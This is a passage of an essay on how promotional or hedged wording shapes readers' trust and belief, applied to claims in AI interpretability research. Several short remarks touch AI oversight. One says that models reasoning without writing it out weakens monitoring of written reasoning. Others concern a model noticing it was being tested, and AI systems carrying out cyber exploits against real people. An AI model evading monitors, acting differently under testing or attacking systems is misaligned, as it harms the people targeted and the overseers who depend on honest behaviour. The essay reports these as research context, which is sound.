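In *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers' interpretation*, Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022) varied the result as well as the wording. They wrote four abstracts for a fictional trial of two back-pain drugs, Naranex and Bulofil. In all four, Naranex reduced disability by 1.31 points more than Bulofil on a 24-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance in two abstracts (p = 0.06) and reached it in the other two (p = 0.04). One abstract in each pair had spin, which included a favourable title, selected subgroups of patients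 and phrases such as "much better".

The researchers analysed answers from 297 people, most of them health students. Each had read one abstract and rated the statement that Naranex was better from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The table shows the median ratings.

| Result | Muted wording | With spin |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.06 | 1 | 6 |
| p = 0.04 | 7 | 7 |

Spin had a very large effect on how readers interpreted the non-significant result. It seemed to have no effect on the significant one, but those readers had already given the highest possible rating without spin, so spin could not have raised it.

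The muted abstracts did not produce well-calibrated beliefs either. Both versions reported the same estimated benefit with almost the same uncertainty, so a reader who followed the evidence would have given similar answers to both. Yet the typical reader completely disagreed with the statement after the muted version and completely agreed after the other. Some people may have disagreed only in the sense that the trial hadn't proved the statement, but many probably read the muted version's phrase "no statistically significant difference" as "no difference". Interpretability researchers could cause the same mistake by reporting only that a probe passed or failed its control, without giving the scores for both.

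### Adding only promotional words

Spin usually changes which results readers see, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of promotional words. Neil Millar and Brian Budgell, who had helped compile the promotional lexicon, tried to do so in a small pilot study, *Impact of hype on clinicians' evaluation of trials* (2023). They took four abstracts about spinal care and added six phrases to each, such as "carefully designed" and "convincing evidence", without changing the results. Twelve chiropractors each read two original abstracts and two with added hype.

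Readers rated each study from 0 to 10 for rigour, novelty, the researchers' competence and their own willingness to use the findings. Novelty averaged 6.5 with hype and 5.5 without, while the other three ratings were slightly lower with hype. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The larger follow-up trial used chiropractic students. Millar and Budgell's interim report, *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical Literature*, gives results for the 36 students who had finished by January 2025. They again found no significant effect, with an estimate of 0.067 points on a ten-point scale. They do not appear to have published the final result. They write that their pilot "suggested that hype may bias clinicians' perceptions", though they acknowledge that the pilot was too small. That is a generous description of a study that found no significant difference.

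The interim trial was small too. If each student read four abstracts, as in the pilot, each question received 72 ratings for hyped abstracts and 72 for originals. Ratings in the pilot had a standard deviation of about 2.2, which would make the standard error of the difference about 0.37. On those assumptions, the 95% confidence interval around the difference of 0.067 runs from roughly −0.65 to 0.79. The trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of one point, but only about a 50% chance of detecting one of 0.71, as in the cancer study. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the trial was too small to show whether there is a small one.

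The 0.067 estimate may also describe only one of the four ratings. Millar and Budgell let the effect of hype differ between questions, and in such a model the main estimate often applies to a single reference question. The extra effect on novelty was 0.517. If they used the usual coding, with hype as the positive direction, hype raised novelty ratings by almost 0.6 points. This was not significant, but it matches the direction of the pilot result. It wouldn't necessarily show bias, because one of the added phrases was "this is the first study to", and readers who believe that have good reason to rate the study as more novel.

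### Readers of news and forums

Spin had a larger effect on patients and their caregivers. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin"* (2019), Boutron and colleagues gave them news stories about drug research, with or without spin, and measured how beneficial they thought the treatment was.

| Research behind the story | Without spin | With spin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
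| Laboratory or animal studies | 5.8 | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Early trials without random assignment | 5.8 | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| Late-stage randomised trials | 4.9 | 7.2 | 2.3 |

Each difference is at least twice as large as the one among cancer clinicians. Even without spin (middle column), readers were no more hopeful about drugs tested in randomised trials on people than about drugs at the laboratory stage. The stories covered different drugs, and some of the late trials may have had disappointing results, so the lower rating for drugs tested in trials could be justified. But there is no sign in the figures that removing spin was enough to make readers weigh the type of evidence.

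Enthusiastic wording can also make readers trust a writer less. In *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information*, König and Jucks (2019) showed 270 people a forum post about using AI to analyse brain scans. Its author introduced himself as either a university scientist or an industry lobbyist. The enthusiastic version added remarks such as "I think the topic is fascinating!" Readers of that version considered the author more manipulative and less knowledgeable, and found his information less credible.

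König and Jucks found that enthusiasm made the scientist seem less honest and less well-meaning, but didn't do the same to the lobbyist, perhaps because readers expect lobbyists to sell things. They had expected enthusiasm to help, especially for scientists, because credible speakers supposedly have more freedom in how they talk. Interpretability researchers at companies may not fit neatly into either role, since they are scientists whose employers sell the models they study.

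The added sentences expressed the author's feelings without exaggerating the findings. Readers can easily tell when an author sounds excited, but they would need to know the experiment to notice that "encodes" is a stronger word than the results support.

In the other experiment with AI material, reported in *The hype effect*, hype had a limited direct effect on the credibility of the scientists. In the experiment, 622 people in the United States each watched one of ten news videos about self-driving cars or AI in finance. The videos differed in how much hype they contained, whether they predicted good or bad outcomes, and whether they seemed to come from a broadcaster or a scientific institution. But only about 62 people saw each video, and ten videos can't cover every combination of these features, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of hype alone.

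People who felt more anxious after watching the coverage rated scientists, journalists and news sources as less credible. This doesn't show that making people anxious reduces their trust, because the researchers didn't assign anxiety at random, and people who already distrusted AI may have been more anxious and less trusting. Participants also rated people and outlets rather than the predictions, so viewers might have believed the exaggerated predictions without changing their opinion of the scientists.

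The effect of sensational wording on belief can also change over time. *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* (Petrova, 2025), a news report, describes five experiments in China in which Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues tested headlines such as "Shocking! Smoking may bring lower back pain." Readers at first believed these less than the same headlines without "Shocking!" When the researchers asked again, after two weeks in some experiments and 54 days in another, belief in the sensational headlines had risen, even when the researchers reminded people of the original wording.

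Zhou and colleagues suggest that people remember the claim but stop associating it with an untrustworthy style. The results fit this explanation, but they don't show that sensational headlines end up more persuasive than plain ones. Petrova describes belief recovering from the initial doubt and doesn't report that it overtook belief in the plain version. All the headlines were true, so the word "Shocking!" at first made people's beliefs less accurate, and the later rise in belief made them more accurate. The same rise would be harmful if the claim were false.

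### Hedges, caveats and ranges

Researchers sometimes worry that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. The evidence is mixed, partly because experimenters have tested very different kinds of uncertainty.

In *Scientific Uncertainty in News Coverage of Cancer Research*, Jensen (2008) gave students news stories that either reported or omitted a study's limitations. Readers trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when the story attributed limitations to the scientists who had done the research. Limitations attributed to outside scientists didn't have the same benefit. This suggests that authors gain more by stating a weakness themselves than by waiting for a critic to do it.

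Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) found evidence that *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*. They measured readers' responses, whereas the trial of altered press releases by Adams and colleagues measured what journalists wrote. König and Jucks also cite an earlier experiment in which people accepted health information more readily when the article used tentative wording, such as "is presumably similar" in place of "is similar".

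Stavrova and colleagues cite several recent studies in which uncertain wording reduced people's trust in a message and its source, and made them less likely to share the message. They also note that people often take an adviser's uncertainty as a sign of incompetence.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from how the uncertainty is expressed. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some readers saw a figure with a numerical range, and others saw a verbal warning that the true figure could be higher or lower. People recognised the uncertainty in both cases. Trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly among those who saw the verbal warning.

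One likely reason is that a range shows how wrong the number could be. Someone who reads that unemployment is between 3.9% and 4.3% can see that the uncertainty hardly matters for most purposes. Someone who reads only that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower" has to guess the size of the error, and may guess too high. The range may also reassure people that somebody measured the uncertainty, while a vague warning can sound evasive.

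Gustafson and Rice's (2020) review of earlier studies, *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, supports part of this explanation. It distinguishes error ranges from gaps in knowledge and from disagreement between experts. Error ranges tended to have positive effects or none, while disagreement was the kind of uncertainty most likely to have negative effects. Readers can't tell how large an error a dispute implies, and they may infer that some of the experts are incompetent.

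But a range can leave out the most serious doubt about a result. If the plural-noun probe had been tested on 500 sentences, its accuracy of 85% would have a confidence interval of about 82% to 88%. That interval would cover only chance variation in which sentences the researchers tested, not the problem that the control score revealed, and readers might even find its narrowness reassuring. Authors therefore do better to quantify their most serious doubt, where they can, than the one that is easiest to calculate.

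A drop in trust after a hedge can be appropriate, because readers should believe a claim less when the evidence for it is weak. The studies that count any drop in trust as a harm can't show whether the writer lost credibility unfairly or readers understood the warning.

### Why the results differ

| Readers | Stronger wording | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer clinicians | Spin in the abstract | Treatment seemed more beneficial, trial less rigorous | *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* |
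| Primary care doctors | Overstated conclusion, with results in full | No change in benefit, conclusion seemed less valid | Shinohara and colleagues |
| Chiropractic students | Six promotional phrases | No clear change | Millar and Budgell |
| Patients and caregivers | Spin in news stories | Treatment seemed much more beneficial | Boutron and colleagues |
| Forum readers | Enthusiastic remarks | Author seemed manipulative and less knowledgeable | König and Jucks |
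| Readers in China | "Shocking!" before a headline | Less belief at first, with a later recovery | Petrova |

The findings seem to conflict largely because the studies measure different outcomes. Obvious enthusiasm tends to reduce trust in the writer, while spin tends to increase belief in the claim. Both can happen to the same reader, as in the cancer study's ratings of benefit and rigour. The correlations between promotional words and citations concern attention rather than trust or belief, since people may cite a paper they doubt.

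Readers can recognise and discount an adjective or an exclamation mark, at least for a while, but a selective account of the results is much harder to discount because they would have to know what is missing. This fits the weak effect of an overstated conclusion on doctors who could see the main result, and the stronger effect of spin in news stories, which usually contain less detail. It doesn't fully explain the Naranex experiment, where every abstract showed the estimate, interval and p-value, and spin still changed the typical answer from 1 to 6. Those abstracts had much heavier spin, and most of the readers were students.

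Expertise probably helps, but the experiments don't establish this. Patients responded more strongly than cancer clinicians, but the patients read news stories and the clinicians read abstracts, so the text may account for the difference. Measuring the effect of expertise would require giving both groups the same texts. *Generics in science communication* does this for a narrower question, comparing how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret conclusions in the bare present tense ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, and with hedges such as "might". The groups interpreted the conclusions differently, so scientists can't safely assume that outsiders will read their conclusions as they do.

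Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Fall for Spin in Medical Literature?* that the language models they tested were more influenced by spin in medical abstracts than human experts were. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a chatbot with this weakness could repeat the spin in a summary that sounds neutral.

### An experiment on interpretability findings

The medical experiments don't show how a regulator would respond to a claim like "this layer encodes refusal". An experiment on interpretability findings would need to present both strong and weak results, each in a promotional and a muted version, to specialists and outsiders.

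The plural-noun probe could supply the weak result. A muted version might read:

> A linear probe predicted grammatical number from this layer with 85% accuracy, compared with 80% on randomly assigned labels.

The promotional version would contain the same numbers:

> Remarkably, this layer encodes grammatical number, which a linear probe reveals with 85% accuracy, compared with 80% on randomly assigned labels.

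For the strong result, the researchers could use a probe that scored only 52% on random labels, and add that patching the layer's activations switched the model between "is" and "are" in most test sentences. A separate set of versions could leave out the control scores. Testing these separately would show whether readers respond to the wording or to the missing information, which most of the experiments on spin could not show.

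Readers would answer a question on each of the four outcomes. For three of them, they could rate the researchers' competence and honesty, the importance of the finding, and their own willingness to build on it or to fund a safety monitor that uses the same method. The fourth is belief, which needs a question with a checkable answer, such as "How likely is it that erasing this information from the layer would make the model worse at choosing between 'is' and 'are'?"

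The main comparison is between how much readers believe the strong result and how much they believe the weak one. Suppose readers of the promotional versions give the strong result an 80% chance of being true and the weak one 70%. If readers of the muted versions give them 75% and 40%, the gap has grown from 10 points to 35, and muted wording has helped readers tell the results apart. If they give them 65% and 55%, the gap is still 10 points, and readers have only become more sceptical of both. In an experiment that included just the weak result, the drop from 70% to 55% would have looked like a success.

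A larger gap could still be too large, as it was between the two muted Naranex abstracts. To check, the researchers would run the erasure experiment themselves and compare the result with the readers' estimates. One common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the reader's probability and o is 1 if the predicted effect occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A reader who says 90% and is wrong scores 0.81, while one who says 60% and is wrong scores 0.36. With only one finding, a reader could score well by luck, so the study would need perhaps twenty, with follow-up results that readers couldn't look up.

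It would also have to be much larger than most of the medical studies. If readers rated belief from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2.3, as in the study of Japanese doctors, detecting a 0.7-point change in the gap with 80% power would take about 1,360 ratings from each audience. That is four times as many as would be needed to detect a 0.7-point difference between two wordings. If each person rated eight summaries of different findings, that would mean about 170 specialists and 170 outsiders, or somewhat more to allow for differences between findings.

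The researchers should ask the same questions again after two weeks without showing the summaries, because the "Shocking!" experiments suggest that initial scepticism may not last. Policy staff often use a finding long after reading about it, and by then they may remember that a layer encodes refusal but not how confident the authors sounded.

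## Rules and habits meant to restrain strong wording

Editors have made rules about wording without waiting for experiments on readers. Some rules restrict particular words, some require claims to match the evidence, and some require authors to disclose what readers need to check this. Critics call it tone-policing when editors or reviewers make authors weaken or remove strong wording. Interpretability has no rules of its own yet, but researchers proposed several in 2026.

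### Rules about words

Howard Bauchner, a former editor of *JAMA*, wrote in 2023 that the JAMA Network's medical journals advise authors against terms such as "groundbreaking". The chemistry journal *ACS Catalysis* screens submissions for words like "outstanding", "excellent" and "unprecedented", according to *Beware ‘persuasive communication devices’ when writing and reading scientific articles* (Corneille, Havemann and colleagues, 2023). More often, reviewers ask authors to tone down their language.

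A short list of extreme words flags few neutral sentences, but it misses a lot of promotion because authors use milder words such as "novel" far more often. Adding "novel" to the list would flag many neutral sentences.

A word list is useful because authors know exactly how to comply with it. Millar and colleagues note that people are told to look out for spin but not told what it looks like in a sentence. A word list doesn't solve that problem. The worst fault in the plural-noun reports was a missing control score, which no word list can detect.

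Editors and reviewers at the life sciences journal *eLife* publish a short assessment with each reviewed paper, using terms from two fixed scales. The scale for importance runs from "useful" (focused scope) through "valuable" (matters to a subfield), "important" (matters beyond one subfield) and "fundamental" (substantially advances a major question) to "landmark" (likely to have widespread influence). The scale for strength of evidence runs from "inadequate" through "incomplete" (only partly supports the main claims), "solid", "convincing" and "compelling" to "exceptional".

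Under this system, an editor could call a probe for deception "important" and the evidence for it "incomplete". The word "groundbreaking" does not separate these two judgements. The authors can still use the word in their abstract, but readers see the assessment beside it.

Readers don't always understand the scales, however. Hardwicke, Schiavone and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical appraisal of eLife's assessment vocabulary*, asked 301 people with graduate degrees to rate hypothetical studies described in these terms. Only 20% put the importance terms in the intended order, and 15% did so for the evidence terms. With the researchers' own alternative vocabulary, the figures were 62% and 67%. The test is strict, since swapping "convincing" and "compelling" counts as a failure, but the results suggest that *eLife* should print the whole scale beside each assessment.

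### Rules about evidence

In the first item on the NeurIPS checklist, authors state whether the claims in their abstract and introduction "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope". According to the guidelines, the claims should match the results and reflect how far those results are likely to generalise. Authors can mention more ambitious goals as motivation if they make clear that the paper doesn't achieve them.

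This rule covers faults that a word list misses, but it depends on people agreeing on what a claim means. An author who uses "encodes" in its weak sense can honestly answer yes when a reviewer who reads it in the strong sense would answer no. The checklist gives them no way to settle the disagreement.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that publishes its reviews, accepts a paper only if its claims are "supported by accurate, convincing and clear evidence." If the evidence falls short, authors can run more experiments or simply reduce the claim. Reviewers also judge whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings, but they are not supposed to reject a paper because they think its impact will be small.

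If authors use strong wording partly to appeal to reviewers, that last instruction may matter as much as the rule about evidence. NeurIPS reviewers also judge a paper's significance and originality, which gives authors an incentive to make larger claims. TMLR removes much of that incentive, though its authors still want people to read and cite their work.

In May 2026, Rangarajan and Krishnan proposed seven further standards for NeurIPS to try out at its 2027 conference:

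- a limit of two new acronyms per abstract
- a readability threshold
- stricter rules on citations
- a figure that explains the main contribution by itself
- a 100-word summary in plain language
- a glossary of acronyms
- open-source software to measure the writing in each submission

The software would count sensational words, and the conference would publish the totals, but none of the standards limits those words. An abstract that used "unprecedented" many times would still pass if it were readable and had few acronyms.

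The readability threshold could even favour overclaims. It relies partly on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula that rewards short sentences and words with few syllables:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

On this formula, where higher scores mean easier reading, "The model knows whether a noun is plural" scores 82 and "Grammatical number is decodable from this layer" scores 18. An author whose abstract fell below the threshold could raise its score by replacing the second sentence with the first. Rangarajan and Krishnan would let authors justify specialist vocabulary in writing, which would help, but changing the verb would be easier. The plain-language summary carries a similar risk, although it also gives authors another hundred words to explain a limitation.

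### A checklist for interpretability claims

The interpretability proposals ask more specific questions. Joshi and colleagues, who scored claims against Pearl's causal ladder, drew up a seven-item checklist for authors. To see how it works, take this invented sentence from an abstract:

> We identify the circuit that controls refusal in language models.

Suppose the researchers gave one model 200 harmful requests, all built from the same template. They replaced the activations of twenty components with activations from harmless requests, and refusals fell from 90% to 35%. They might complete the checklist like this:

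| Item | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. What did we measure? | The change in refusal rate after patching twenty components |
| 2. What rung is our evidence on? | Intervention |
| 3. What rung does our claim need? | Intervention, if "controls" means "changes" |
| 4. Is the evidence on a high enough rung? | Yes, on that reading |
| 5. What alternatives remain? | Other sets of components may have the same effect |
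| 6. What did we vary to test robustness? | Nothing |
| 7. Where does the claim apply? | One model and one template |

The answers lead to a different sentence:

> In one language model, patching twenty components with activations from harmless requests reduced refusals from 90% to 35% on 200 harmful requests built from one template. We did not search for other sets of components with the same effect.

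The check on rungs, the paper's central idea, led to no changes here, because the original sentence passes it on a lenient reading of "controls". The improvements came from stating the measurement, the alternatives and the scope. Authors can therefore benefit from the checklist without first deciding which rung a word like "encodes" belongs on. The drawback is that the revision is about four times as long as the original. In a title, "Twenty components that affect refusal in one language model" would be enough.

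Joshi and colleagues also recommend describing the researchers' tool instead of the model, as in a report that sparse autoencoders "struggle to reach baseline". This habit is useful, but a sentence about a tool can still exaggerate, as "our probe reads the model's mind" would.

### Disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, start from what has to be true for an experiment to support a causal claim. This is the second of the two audits of interpretability wording. Economists don't agree on which causal methods to trust, but they expect a paper to state its assumptions so that others can attack them. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same, in five steps:

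1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change if it were wrong, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what would remain of the conclusions if the key assumptions failed.

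The fourth step is less demanding than it looks, because authors can comply by describing a possible finding without running a new experiment. The paper is also inconsistent about how many core assumptions authors must test or stress. Its opening statement of the position requires only one, while the full version covers them all.

Lin and Liu apply the rule to the 2022 circuit analysis of GPT-2 small. The researchers would have had to state three assumptions: that the circuit included every route by which the model identifies the indirect object, that patching didn't activate a parallel circuit, and that their score captured the behaviour they wanted to explain. The next year, other researchers showed that patching can produce the expected change through a direction the model doesn't normally depend on. With the assumptions stated, readers would have known which claim that result threatened.

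The rule would have helped less with the sentence about Charlie's roller skates, where the circuit's explanation fails because a third person is involved. None of the three assumptions specifies which sentences the explanation covers, but item 7 of the checklist does, so the two proposals work better together than alone.

Researchers often treat the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary as the model's own basic units. According to Lin and Liu, earlier papers had relied on this assumption without stating it. Leask and colleagues (2025) found that about a third of the entries in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, so the supposed units depend partly on dictionary size.

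The rule applies only to causal claims, which leaves a gap. Lin and Liu say that researchers who see their work as engineering can avoid the rule by describing their results without causal language. That would often be an improvement. But an author could also delete "causes", keep "the circuit" and call the claim an association, so reviewers would still have to check the verbs and nouns for implied causal claims.

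### Reviewing after publication

Checklists and disclosure rules apply when a paper is published, but a claim can fail later. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper found that each was partly right and that differences in method had made their results hard to compare. A reader of only one of the first two papers would have had no reason to doubt it.

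Lan and colleagues propose continuous collaborative reviewing, in which researchers keep examining a paper after peer review. The first of its three parts is a public platform for replications, failed experiments, criticisms and partial results that are too small for a paper. Much of this material already exists in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where it is hard to find and easily lost.

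The second part turns lessons from the platform into guidelines. For example, someone might propose that every circuit paper run a particular test. Others would argue for or against it using results on the platform, and the guideline would change as evidence came in.

The third part is software that records which claims depend on which experiments and assumptions. If a replication undermined an assumption, the software would lower the rating of every claim that relied on that assumption and alert the people following those claims. Readers who saw "this layer encodes refusal" in an abstract could then learn months later that a control had failed.

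The software is the most ambitious part and the easiest to misuse. It calculates how likely a claim is to be true, but someone first has to say how strongly each experiment supports the claim, which is what people dispute. A rating of 73% could look more authoritative than the judgements behind it. Lan and colleagues say that people should make the final decision and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

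The platform also needs users and has none yet. Researchers get little credit for checking small parts of other people's papers. Lan and colleagues hope that public profiles listing a person's reviews and replications would help, just as programmers use a record of their code when looking for work. It is not known whether employers would value these profiles.

### Do the rules work?

Nobody has tested the interpretability proposals. Evidence from medicine suggests that it matters how specific a rule is and whether anyone enforces it.

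In *A randomized trial of an editorial intervention to reduce spin in the abstract's conclusion* (2021), Ghannad, Yang and colleagues worked with the journal *BMJ Open*, which sent some authors short instructions on avoiding spin when it invited them to revise their manuscripts. Afterwards, 31 of 54 abstracts in that group (57%) still had spin in the conclusion, compared with 34 of 54 (63%) in the control group. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of 24 percentage points to an increase of 13, so the instructions may have reduced spin, but they clearly didn't eliminate it.

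Hopewell and colleagues (2012) found more encouraging results for a list of specific items that clinical trial abstracts should report. Abstracts improved in leading medical journals whose editors actively enforced the list, but not clearly in the others. The study didn't randomly assign journals to enforce the list, and abstracts that report more items don't necessarily make more modest claims. Still, "report the control score" looks like a more promising instruction than "avoid spin", because an editor can see at once whether the author has followed it.

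Rules often fail when they aren't enforced. Corneille and colleagues cite a study of economics journals that required authors to make their data available, which found that only 47.5% of articles complied. Rangarajan and Krishnan support their own proposals with a study by Hohmann and colleagues, who found that medical journals with enforced style guides had steadier or improving readability. But Hohmann and colleagues didn't measure whether the guides reduced hype, and journals that enforce a style guide may also employ better editors.

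TMLR would be a good place to look for evidence about machine learning. Researchers could count how often its reviewers ask for a weaker claim, compare the first and final versions of each abstract, and check whether the wording or the experiments changed. They could do the same at a conference whose reviewers also judge significance.

### Work that never goes to a venue

The venue rules don't apply to work that researchers publish themselves. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and the global workspace paper both appeared on Anthropic's own site and reached a large audience without needing a conference's approval. The rules also don't cover blog posts, videos or posts on X, even when these describe a paper that went through review.

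Lin and Liu included work from Anthropic's site in their audits, which shows that outsiders can apply the same standards to it, though they can't make the company change its wording. Collaborative reviewing has the same limit, but it could attach criticism to a paper that no journal had handled.

Laboratories can adopt rules voluntarily. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) open with a request that readers treat the results like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting "rather than a mature paper". This is a good caveat because it tells readers what kind of evidence to expect before they see any. More readers would see it if each post repeated it, since many follow a link straight to one result. Anthropic also published outside commentaries with the workspace paper, including Nanda's mixed replication. This gave readers criticism on the first day, though Anthropic chose whom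 to invite.

### Replacement, ritual and uneven enforcement

Authors can replace a banned word with another that is just as promotional. Promotional adjectives in grant applications already replace one another without any ban. An author who can't write "unprecedented" may write "the first" instead. This is an improvement if the claim is true, because readers can check it.

Word bans could also make the problem worse by leading authors to replace strong adjectives with strong verbs. For example, "remarkable evidence about how the model refuses" might become "we explain how the model refuses", and readers would probably find "explain" harder to discount than "remarkable". No one seems to have checked whether word bans have this effect. A first test could compare the verbs in *ACS Catalysis* before and after it began screening, with another chemistry journal as a control.

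Rules that reward caution can lead authors to add hedges as a formality. The audit by Joshi and colleagues avoided this by ignoring hedges, so adding "may" could not improve a paper's score. Lin and Liu acknowledge that their numbered sections could turn into boilerplate, and want guidance to help reviewers tell a real assumption from a standard paragraph. A simple test of a caveat is whether the authors name a result that would change their minds, as in "we would abandon this explanation if a second circuit reproduced the behaviour". "Our findings may not generalise" fails this test because it names no such result.

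Reviewers may also apply the rules unevenly. Corneille and colleagues list 22 misleading devices, one of which is demanding stronger evidence from researchers with a competing view. A reviewer could easily do this by objecting to the word "demonstrates" in a rival's paper but not in a friend's. Uneven enforcement could also fall more heavily on women, who already seem to gain fewer citations from promotional words than men do.

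Honest reviewers would disagree too. In Lin and Liu's audit of 30 papers, two people used the same instructions to judge how fully each abstract disclosed its assumptions. They agreed on 57% of the papers, with a kappa of only 0.26. Lin and Liu argue that this strengthens their case, because current papers don't state their assumptions clearly enough to code. They may be right, but then reviewers couldn't apply the rule consistently until authors had adopted the numbered section. Software would be more consistent, but the best hype classifier in Batalo's study got about one sentence in seven wrong.

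The best remedy for uneven enforcement is to require reviewers to name the missing evidence. If a reviewer writes "You tested one template, so say so" instead of "Tone this down," the author has a specific claim to dispute, and another reviewer can check whether it's true.

### Underclaiming

Understated claims can also mislead. Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, argued this in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), when many language researchers were trying to correct exaggerated claims about AI. He thought some of them had overcorrected and were making the systems of the time sound weaker than they were.

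One of Bowman's examples was a 2017 experiment in which researchers added a distracting sentence to a passage and computer systems failed to answer questions about it. Later papers cited this as a weakness of current systems, although newer models had become much better at the same test. He also criticised broad conclusions from tests whose authors chose questions because a particular model got them wrong. Such a test can show where that model fails, but its score is weak evidence of how often models fail in general.

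Bowman worried that underclaiming would damage researchers' credibility once people saw that the systems worked. Underclaiming could also leave researchers and policymakers unprepared for the harm that more capable systems might do. He recommended naming the system tested and comparing it with the best available one.

The examples are now old, but the argument still holds, and the mistake is probably more harmful than it was. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Someone who cited an older model's failure at such tasks as evidence that written reasoning is enough to monitor current models would be giving false reassurance, even if they hedged the claim heavily.

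Interpretability researchers can underclaim about their methods too. Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders score well on random networks, which is a good reason to distrust one automatic score. The finding doesn't show that every experiment with a sparse autoencoder is meaningless, and it doesn't refute an experiment in which changing an entry had the predicted effect.

Some of the rules would not flag understated claims. The score that Joshi and colleagues gave each claim can't fall below zero, so a paper that proved necessity but reported only a correlation would get a perfect score. Such a paper would also meet TMLR's criterion, because its evidence supports the understated claim. The NeurIPS wording is better here, because a claim that leaves out half of what a paper established doesn't "accurately reflect" its contributions.

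Restrained wording should avoid terms like "groundbreaking" but still convey the size of the result. Lindsey writes that AI systems have carried out "cyber exploits directed at real people and systems". This contains no promotional adjective and is still alarming, as it should be. "Models sometimes behaved unexpectedly" would sound more measured but would hide what the systems did.

### Changing the aim

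Researchers can also restrain their claims by changing their goals. For years, the most ambitious goal in mechanistic interpretability was to reverse-engineer a network completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from this goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a turn to "pragmatic interpretability", or choosing problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on them directly.

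The team works with proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for a larger safety goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet could tell that researchers were testing it, in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

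Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with Nanda, writes that interpretability has generated "enormous hype" and that, in Nanda's view, its most ambitious vision "is probably dead". Summarizing this as "interpretability has failed" would be an underclaim, since Nanda's team still does interpretability and expects it to be useful.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, and to new ways of describing what models do at different levels of detail. Lindsey's reasons are that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and that investigators need to find out why some models have misbehaved.

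Neither announcement amounts to an admission that earlier papers overclaimed. A team can drop a goal because it was too hard, because another became urgent, or both, and the tone of a post doesn't show which. Some researchers think the change is a mistake. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have given one.

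Practical aims make some claims easier to check. "Our probe caught 90% of the harmful requests in this set" can be tested directly, whereas "we understand how the model refuses" has no agreed test. But a practical claim can still be too broad. Joshi and colleagues point out that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work on the proxy and fail elsewhere. They cite sparse autoencoder probes that failed when the data changed. If the probe in the example failed in the same way, "our probe detects harmful requests" would be an overclaim, even though the 90% figure was correct.

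The new aims also have a rough deadline of six to 18 months from December 2026, whereas nobody could have said when to expect a full understanding of a neural network. By June 2028, readers should be able to check whether the work Lindsey describes helped to catch or explain misbehaviour that other methods had missed.
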